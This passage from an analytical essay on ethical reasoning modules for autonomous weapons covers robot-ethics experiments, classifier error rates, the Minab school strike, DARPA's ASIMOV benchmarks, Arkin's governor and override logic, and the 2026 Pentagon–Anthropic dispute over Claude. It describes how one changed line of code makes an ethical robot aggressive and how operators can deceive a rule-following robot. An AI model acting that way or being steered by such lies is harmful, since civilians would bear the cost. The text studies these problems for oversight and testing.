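| Competitive | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield changed a single line of code between versions. The aggressive robot gained nothing by making the other player lose. It could do this because, like the helpful robot, it could predict where the human was going, had information about what would hurt them, and could influence their choice.

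The experiments were small, with a few repetitions of each case and a robot in place of the person, but that was enough to show that such a change is possible. It is less clear how far the result applies to weapons. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, which is convincing for a robot that has to understand people to help them. An armed robot can already find and shoot people without an ethical module, and a module that only blocks attacks adds much less that someone could misuse. A module that infers people's intentions, as the richer logics require, adds more.

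Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy in which the robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shuts down if it can't. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. A military robot would also risk losing its connection in combat. They concluded that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and needs regulation and legislation, because responsibility lies with people, not robots.

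That conclusion seems right for a manufacturer or an army. seL4 and a hardware root of trust can stop a thief or a hostile program from changing the decisive line of code, but they can't stop the people who hold the signing keys. Secure boot would accept all three versions of the robot's code if they were signed with the right key.

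## Testing the module and approving the weapon

Before an army signs a module's code for use, it needs to know how the whole robot will behave with the module installed. Proving the code correct doesn't show this, because the module relies on other software to describe the scene, and that description may be false.

### The robot and the soda cans

Gordon Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, isolates this problem by imagining a robot whose only moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans unless the tower belongs to the operator. The rule is so simple that the moral reasoning can't go wrong, so any bad behaviour must come from the robot's beliefs about the room.

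The robot refuses when an operator orders it to knock down somebody else's red tower of cans. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it knocks the tower down, because nothing in its program connects that movement with the tower's collapse. A programmer can add the connection, but will then need more rules for a tower hidden behind the first or one that topples into its neighbour. A robot with enough of these rules may spend so long working out consequences that it never acts, which philosophers of AI call the frame problem.

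The operator can also lie, for example by telling the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. If the robot trusts its sensors over the operator, the operator can instead claim that the owner has given the tower away. Briggs then imagines a robot that stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. The dishonest operator can't fool this robot, but it also ignores honest people who only mixed up the towers.

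Better AI has made the frame problem much less of an obstacle. A current model can easily predict that one falling tower will hit the next, but it is no better able than Briggs's robot to check a claim about ownership when nothing in the room shows who the owner is. In war, an officer who wants to destroy a clinic could enter it in the database as a barracks, and the module would approve the attack.

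### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

Most false descriptions will come from honest mistakes, which Arkin's governor guards against with its certainty threshold. How much protection the threshold gives depends heavily on where the robot is.

Suppose a robot watches 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are fighters. Its classifier recognises 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians.

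| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| In view | 20 | 980 |
| Flagged as fighters | 19 | 19.6 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 960.4 |

The classifier labels 98% of people correctly, yet about half of the people it flags are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

The module can't correct this, because it receives about 39 identical reports of a fighter. If the people are inside the permitted area and no protected site is nearby, the rules allow all of those attacks.

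The certainty score can mislead in the same way. Suppose the engineers tested the classifier on 500 fighters and 500 civilians. It would flag 475 fighters and 10 civilians, so they might reasonably give each flag a certainty of 98%. In the town, the same flag is right only 49% of the time, but a governor with a threshold of 95% would accept it. The software therefore has to adjust its certainty to the proportion of fighters in the area, which an army may know only roughly.

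A stricter threshold would flag fewer civilians but miss more fighters. If it cut the false flags to 0.1% of civilians but found only 60% of the fighters, the robot would flag 12 fighters and about one civilian. It would miss eight fighters instead of one, and some of those eight may go on to kill people. An engineer can measure this trade-off but can't decide which point on it is acceptable.

Another remedy is to require two checks to flag someone. That would leave about 18 fighters and 0.4 civilians flagged if the errors were independent, but such errors usually aren't. If a cameraman's tripod looks like a rocket launcher, it will probably still look like one a second later. A second check helps much more if it uses different evidence, such as what the man does next.

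### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The evidence strongly suggests that the United States fired them. Just Security reports that missile fragments were consistent with the Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to operate. Officials familiar with an internal Pentagon inquiry said more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent, said 168 children and 14 adults died. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the inquiry's findings. It still had not released them in late November.

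People had selected this target in advance, so the missile was not an autonomous weapon as defined here. The case matters because a legal check seems to have been in place but to have relied on the wrong facts. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the site was probably on a target list that military lawyers scrutinise, and that they would have removed it if anyone had identified it as a school.

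The outdated intelligence is the best-established part of the story. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. By about 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound it was once part of. Images from the next year showed bright paint, a football field and markings for children's games. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Targeting officials relied on images that were about seven years old.

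Haste and staff cuts made it less likely that anyone would notice. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the Pentagon had cut the teams that map where civilians are, and none of their members reviewed the site. Officials told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

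AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, and he argues that AI could have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet, where the school was easy to find. Officials in Bloomberg's later account, relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, do count AI among the causes. According to that account, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

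These accounts are compatible. Maven may have worked as designed while its users assumed that it was also doing a check that nobody had built. An ethical reasoning module could lead to the same mistake, because a gunner may believe that it verifies the facts it is given when it only applies rules to them.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The White House dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

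A module with a rule against attacking schools would not have protected the school, because the main database listed it as a military site. A rule about evidence might have worked. Such a module could block an attack on a building if it had no image of the building from the past month, or if any connected database contained a conflicting note. The seven-year-old images would have failed the first test. The second would have worked only if somebody had connected the system that held the 2019 note. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies.

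Rules about evidence will block some lawful attacks when clouds hide a target or a photograph is five weeks old. That seems acceptable for a building that planners have had on a list for years, but perhaps not for a rocket launcher that will move in ten minutes.

The campaign moved so fast that even a low error rate would have been serious. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If one in 200 of the 13,000 had been wrongly listed, the campaign would have struck 65 wrong targets.

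### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical performance

Testing a robot's ethics requires a set of situations and a way to score what the robot does in them. DARPA set out to develop both through its ASIMOV programme. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the agency chose autonomous weapons as the hardest case and said it would fund the tests but not the weapons.

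The programme is based on two measurements, the ethical difficulty of a situation and the readiness of a machine to act ethically in a given use. A lone tank in a desert is an easy case, but the same tank in a crowded market, with the radio jammed and orders that have just changed, is a hard one. DARPA took the idea of readiness from the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to practical use.

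Teams were to break the Pentagon's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into smaller parts until each was something a computer could record. For a weapon, these include whether it checked the no-strike list, how much collateral damage it estimated and whether it could have moved to another target. The test software would read such intermediate steps through "test ports" in the weapon's program. The steps matter for judging a module, since a robot that spares a clinic only because it failed to detect it should not get credit for restraint.

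DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each. The second was to add harder situations, including perfidy, in which fighters exploit the law's protection, for example by pretending to surrender before they attack. DARPA also set numerical targets for the benchmark:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations that the benchmark can measure | 80% | 95% |
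| Repeatability | Share of trials in which slight variations still get the correct level | 68% | 95% |

These targets apply to the benchmark, not to any weapon. They also assume that somebody already knows the correct level, which is the hardest part to determine. Testers can check a thermometer against boiling water, but they have no such fixed point for judging whether a robot showed due care. DARPA planned to use an advisory group on ethics, law and society to help judge the results.

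By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven contracts, to CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The University of New South Wales works with Arizona State University, according to *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (ASU News, 2025). Saab calls its method "incremental stressing", which resembles an adaptive exam. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

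### A drone that did its job too well

The most informative result so far is a benchmark called *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), which is very probably a product of ASIMOV. *REBAR* doesn't mention ASIMOV, but DARPA funded the work, several of the team belong to Kitware, and the benchmark uses the programme's principles, readiness levels and test ports.

The team broke the five principles into 135 observable behaviours and tested a simulated quadcopter that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marks what it finds. They created 215 set-ups by varying the drone's direction of approach, how well the targets were concealed, and the number and closeness of civilians.

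The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually completed its mission. It was bad at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in the benchmark's easy set-ups. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

This failure isn't surprising, because none of the listed conditions for engaging a target concerned bystanders. The conditions were a confident detection, several views from different angles and a consistent label from frame to frame. The test is therefore better evidence about the benchmark than about drones in general. It revealed a missing rule even though an ordinary score for mission success would have looked excellent. An obvious next experiment is to run the same drone through the same scenes with and without an ethical reasoning module, which would directly test whether a module makes a given weapon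 less harmful, at least in simulation.

Diller and colleagues can also replace the drone's camera software with perfect information or with deliberately degraded information. A module's tester should do both. If the module approves an unlawful attack when it has accurate information, its rules or reasoning are at fault. If it errs only when it uses the camera software's output, someone has to improve that software or make the module rely on it less.

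The scoring needs more care than a single number suggests. Each behaviour has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the drone's score in a run is the difficulty of the easiest behaviour at which it succeeded. A separate confidence figure records how many behaviours it got right. Diller and colleagues give an example with three behaviours, rated 30, 80 and 50:

| Run | Result | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
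| 1 | Succeeds at all three | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | Fails the one rated 30 | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | 40 | 83% |

A drone that succeeded at everything in both runs would score 30, so failing at something raised the score to 40. Diller and colleagues therefore report the two numbers together, but a buyer who looked only at the score would choose the worse drone.

The difficulty ratings have a similar quirk, because a behaviour is rated only as difficult as its easiest factor. In the team's example for spotting vehicles, thick fog on a day without rain gets the same rating as perfect weather. This is cautious when the drone succeeds, because success in a scene rated easy certifies very little, but it also means that a failure in thick fog can count as a failure in an easy scene. The poor results near bystanders in "easy" set-ups may therefore include scenes that were hard in some respect, though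 a drone with no rule about bystanders would probably have failed anyway.

A perfect result also wouldn't prove that a robot never attacks unlawfully. If it makes no unlawful attack in *n* independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 215 runs, that limit is 1.4%, or 14 unlawful attacks in 1,000 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flawless runs. Simulation makes that feasible, and REBAR can generate tens of thousands of variations of a scene. But the result applies only to the simulated world, so it doesn't cover an enemy who does something nobody thought to simulate. Diller and colleagues also note that some things, such as the reliability of a physical kill switch, can't be measured in simulation.

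### Missions that a computer can check in advance

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School check the mission plan before the robot leaves. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) bases this approach on how a naval vessel divides its work. Junior sailors carry out single orders such as turning the rudder, officers direct tasks such as searching an area, and the captain decides what the ship should be doing. The checks apply at the captain's level because most of the ethical control belongs there.

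A mission is a chart of goals, and each goal has three possible exits: success, failure and constraint. The robot takes the constraint exit when it detects that continuing would break a rule. For example, suppose an underwater robot must search a bay for mines and destroy any it finds. If the search succeeds, the robot moves on to destroying the mine. If its sonar breaks permanently, it takes the failure exit and goes home. If a fishing boat is drifting above the mine, it takes the constraint exit, which might lead it to wait or to ask a commander. If the robot treated this as an ordinary failure, it would go home and leave the mine in place.

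The team translates the chart into a formal language called OWL and uses a program to check it. The program can confirm that the assigned robots are capable of the mission's goals and that no route through the chart has a robot breaking a constraint. It can also check that at least one route might achieve the goals, which guards against a mission so restricted that it can't succeed. A constraint can require the robot to consult a human before it uses lethal force. An earlier version used the programming language Prolog, but the team dropped it because the checks might never have finished, which is also a risk with a theorem prover.

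This system is simpler than the logics of Bringsjord's laboratory, which is an advantage because an officer can read the chart without training in logic. Brutzman and colleagues also want every robotic failure to be traceable to a particular person, and an approved chart with a name on it helps with that.

Two features of OWL can cause a checker to miss errors. First, OWL treats missing facts as unknown. If a rule requires every robot to be able to recognise something, and nobody has entered what a particular robot can recognise, OWL may infer that the robot has the ability instead of reporting an error. Second, OWL allows one thing to have two names. If a goal may have only one successor and a planner enters two by mistake, OWL may infer that they are the same goal. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid these problems.

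The larger weakness is an entry in the plan called "canIdentify", which records that a robot can recognise when it is about to break a given constraint. The proof assumes this entry is true, as Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge. The mission therefore passes every check even if the underwater robot can't tell a fishing boat from a floating log. A sensible army would require test results behind each "canIdentify" entry, including the conditions under which they hold. A robot shown to recognise fishing boats only in calm water by day would then fail the check for a mission on a stormy night.

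### Language models near the decision

Language models can read a rule and a situation in ordinary English, so they can be tested on some tasks that older modules couldn't attempt. A useful test would change one fact at a time. For example, a school is protected, but it may lose that protection if the enemy stores rockets in it, and it should regain it if the enemy removed the rockets last month. A model that refuses every case containing the word "school" gets two of these three cases right without applying the rule. The tester should also describe the same facts in the flat language of a target list, where the school may appear only as a numbered structure.

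Testing how well a model reads documents may be more urgent for now than testing its legal judgment. Albergotti reports that Anthropic's model Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven. A summary that left out a sentence like the analyst's note from 2019 could do as much damage as a wrong legal conclusion, and a later reader would have no reason to suspect the omission. Testers could plant one disqualifying fact in a few hundred pages of intelligence and measure how often the summary includes it.

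Language models also write tests. Diller and colleagues use one to turn written scenarios into simulations. If the module under test relied on the same model, the two might share blind spots, and the tests would then omit the situations that the module can't handle. People, or at least a different model, should write some of the scenarios.

### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Test results matter legally when a state decides whether to adopt the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty doesn't specify how to test the weapon or require states to publish the result. The United States never ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

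The phrase "some or all circumstances" suits autonomous weapons well. Where half of the people in view are fighters, about 2% of those flagged by the classifier in the example above are civilians, compared with about 51% in the town. A reviewer who asks only whether the weapon is lawful has to give one answer for both places. It would make more sense to approve it for a front line that civilians have left and prohibit its use in towns.

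A module makes the review harder because its settings can change what the weapon does. Lowering the certainty threshold from 99% to 80% before a mission changes no code, but it could make the weapon much more likely to hit the wrong target. Rules of engagement can change overnight, too quickly for a legal office to repeat the full review each time. Reviewers could instead approve a range for each setting and have the module reject anything outside it, but a retrained classifier should go through all the tests again before anyone installs it.

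### Directive 3000.09 and the memo of January 2026

American policy on these weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon is the most often cited, and other countries have adopted similar ones. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. They must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

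The quoted words don't require a person to approve each target, although an article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies describes the directive as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. A commander who chose the type of target, the area and the hours of operation could argue that this was an appropriate level of judgment. A module that enforced those limits would support the argument, but it couldn't make the judgment itself.

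On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement of human judgment. Six months later, however, Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still described the requirement as established in the directive. The evidence suggests that the requirement survived, but it may be less secure than before. According to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026), a new Pentagon team can waive requirements that slow the adoption of AI, unless they are in statute. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so the team might be able to waive its safeguards.

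On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the human-judgment standard and the directive's review process into statute, making them harder to set aside. The Arms Control Association reports that covered systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, comply with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

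The bill doesn't require an ethical reasoning module, but a module that logged its inputs and verdicts would meet much of the demand for records. The committee also wants a central collection of failures and near misses. A module's vetoes would be a good source, because every justified veto marks an unlawful attack that nearly happened. Investigators could check a sample of the vetoes and build a record of errors from real missions, which simulations can't provide.

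The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to establish that the weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December 2026, so the committee's provisions were not yet law.

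## Deciding who may change, override or withhold the module

If nobody can alter a module, its errors are permanent. Suppose its programmers class white lorries as military transports, and a relief agency later starts delivering food in white lorries. The robot will treat the agency's drivers as lawful targets. But if someone can alter the module, it will enforce whatever rules that person enters. An officer who can correct the entry for white lorries may also be able to delete the rule protecting hospitals.

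A designer can soften this dilemma by making restrictions easy to add and hard to remove. One officer could then add a rule protecting the relief agency within a minute, but deleting the hospital rule would take several people. Adding restrictions can also lead to deaths, however. If an enemy agent added "never fire at anything in the air", a robot guarding a field hospital could no longer shoot down rockets. The designer still has to choose whom to trust with each kind of change.

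### Who could hold the key

Researchers could refuse to give an army their module, or license it with conditions. They know its weak points best, but they rarely see real missions, their grants end, and once they publish a method anyone can copy it. Refusal can also backfire, because the army may field the weapon without the module.

A manufacturer could sign every software update, refuse to sell a version without the module, or keep a way to disable the robot remotely. It can correct a fault in every robot it has sold, which no single commander can do. But it wants to keep its customers, so it may give in when a large one objects. A remote switch is also dangerous, because an enemy who stole the manufacturer's key could disable all the robots at once.

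The government that buys the robot has the best claim to write the legal rules. It has to obey the laws of war, it answers to courts and perhaps to voters, and it can require the same rules from every supplier. But it also has the most to gain from loosening those rules when a war is going badly, and it may keep the change secret. One remedy is to require a second key to change the rules, held by a body outside the defence ministry, such as a parliamentary committee.

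Commanders need to change the rules of engagement, sometimes overnight, because they learn things no programmer could foresee. They are also under the most pressure to relax the rules, since their own troops are in danger. A module could let a commander add restrictions freely but remove them only within limits lawyers have approved beforehand.

A state that exports the robot could lock the legal rules before delivery and keep the key. According to press reports in 2022, the United States built a limit into the HIMARS rocket launchers it sent to Ukraine, modifying them so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles. Locking the legal rules could protect civilians from a brutal buyer. But a buyer may reasonably fear that the exporter will use its key in a later dispute, and may prefer a seller that doesn't keep one.

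### Arkin's Responsibility Advisor

Arkin's design divides control among several people, partly through the two-key rule for changes to the encoded laws of war. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) add a program, the Responsibility Advisor, that requires people to accept responsibility before the robot leaves and again if they override it. They also assign responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into a form the robot can use.

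Before a mission, the operator goes through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the program checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved.
3. The program displays each obligation to use force in plain language, with news cases that raise similar ethical questions. The operator has to accept the obligations one at a time.
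4. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types a name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The program passes the rules to the ethical governor only after that. The record would help an investigator find out which rules were active and who had agreed to them.

In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and prepared two missions. One was the gathering in the cemetery, and the other came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew wounds a man and then receives an instruction to kill him. The program displayed the relevant rules both times, including those on prisoners. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to test whether the advice makes people follow the law more closely, which an army would need to know.

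It probably would not have much effect on a busy operator. People routinely accept software licences without reading them, and an operator who prepares the same mission every morning will probably start clicking through the obligations too. The operator also accepts a plain-language description, but the governor evaluates a formula that may differ from that description, as it does for the cemetery rule.

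Andreas Matthias argues that people can't fairly answer for a learning machine whose behaviour they can't predict. Arkin and colleagues reply that their ethical components use rules that people can read, and that any changes happen between missions, when the operator can get an explanation from the program. That is a fair answer for the rules, but it doesn't cover a learned classifier that mistakes a tripod for a rocket launcher, because the operator can't inspect the classifier by reading its rules. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) raises the related problem of emergent behaviour, in which interacting parts of a complex system do something that nobody programmed. A signature identifies someone to question afterwards without giving that person any more control over the robot.

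### Permitting fire and stopping it

An override can permit an attack that the governor has blocked or stop one that it has approved. Arkin and colleagues treat the two very differently. In Communications of the ACM, Arkin compares the second kind to "a big red button", which the operator can press alone and without explanation.

To permit a blocked attack, two authorised people must each send a valid message, in the right order, and neither message may come from the robot's own platform. The operator must read and tick off each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. From that point, the robot counts as an extension of the soldiers who control it, and they take full responsibility.

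The reasoning behind the permitting override comes from Michael Walzer, who thought that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war and then bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues want the robot to follow the law whatever the consequences, and leave any such exception to people. But they generally advise against using the override and suggest that designers might be wise to leave it out, in which case the robot could err only by failing to fire.

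Their table for combining the governor's verdict with the operator's override has a dangerous flaw:

| Governor's verdict | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't fire | Off | The robot can't fire |
| Don't fire | On | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Off | The robot can fire |
| Fire | On | The robot can't fire |

This is the logical function "exclusive or", in which the override reverses the verdict. Suppose the governor approves an attack on a truck, and the operator sees a child climb in and switches on the override. A second later the camera software detects the child too, so the governor changes its verdict to "don't fire". The override is still on, so a program that followed the table literally would now let the robot fire without a second key, even though the operator was trying to stop the attack.

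The remedy is to use two separate signals:

can fire = (governor approves OR two keys permit) AND NOT stop

A stop then always prevents fire, whatever the governor does next.

Treating an override that permits an attack differently from one that stops it seems right in most cases, because nobody can reverse a killing, while an operator who stops an attack by mistake can often resume it. The exception is a robot that protects people, since a mistaken stop could let a rocket hit a field hospital. An enemy who learned to send the stop signal could also disarm the robot without removing anything from it. One person should therefore be enough to order a stop, but the robot should check who sent the order and keep a record of it.

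The second key is weaker protection than it seems. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the operator's immediate superior should ideally hold it, and that person may have ordered the attack. A military lawyer outside the unit would be more independent but harder to reach quickly.

Whether a permitting override does more good than harm depends on how well people can recognise a mistaken veto. Suppose a module issues 100 vetoes, of which 90 are correct and 10 are mistaken. If officers override 80% of the mistaken vetoes and only 10% of the correct ones, they would release eight lawful attacks and nine unlawful ones. Leaving out the override would prevent the nine unlawful attacks, and the army might still carry out some of the eight lawful ones with a weapon that a soldier controls directly.

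### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought publicly over who sets the limits on military uses of Claude. Anthropic was withholding permission to use a capability. Claude isn't an ethical reasoning module, and Anthropic wasn't offering to put one in a weapon. A weapon still works if its module is withheld, but an army that loses access to a model has to replace it before it can do the same work.

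The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

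In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

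Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

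Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designations on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

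The Pentagon quickly signed an agreement with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch. The court's order mentions a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on, and a leaked memo in which Amodei called it "safety theater". Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. It couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. A technical layer could in principle enforce such restrictions, but it would block only the uses it recognises, and its value would depend on who could change it.

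### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

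In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin emphasised that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

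The D.C. Circuit took a broader view of what a supplier can do to a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant under the statute.

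*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had by this stage dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. In the case that Lin's order describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model.

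Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her wording seems the more natural description of what Anthropic did, since the company had stated its terms openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the majority could point to a real difference in wording between the statutes, and Huamani reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

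On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

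Anthropic entered December with one designation struck down and the other in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the surviving designation doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect companies that sell ethical modules, which are meant to stop a weapon from doing certain things. If a supplier added a module on its own initiative, with rules stricter than the law, the Pentagon could describe this as manipulating the product. Arkin's rule against attacking anyone near a cemetery is stricter than the law, since such an attack can sometimes be lawful. The supplier's risk would be much lower if the Pentagon ordered the module and approved its rules.

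A second difficulty comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, in which Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Even a module that contained only the laws of war would sometimes block a lawful attack by mistake. A careful supplier would want the contract to specify how many of these mistakes the Pentagon will tolerate.

### Whether a company or a government should set the limits

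The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who uses force badly but can't remove the head of a technology company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Congress and the courts also limit what the military may do, and if each supplier added its own conditions, the military would have to work out which tools it could use for which mission.

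*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also points to a practical problem, the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael's best example was a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. That would have given Anthropic something like Arkin's second key. An army can't sensibly depend on reaching a company's executives during a battle, even if the company meant the offer as a concession.

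Michael has also described the disagreement more broadly than the evidence supports. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Lin's order describes only two remaining restrictions.

Anthropic's case rests mainly on knowledge of its product. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He presented the restrictions as based on an understanding of how the models behave and fail, not as second-guessing military operations. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. Anthropic also objected on moral grounds, telling the court that dropping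 the restrictions would contradict its deeply held values.

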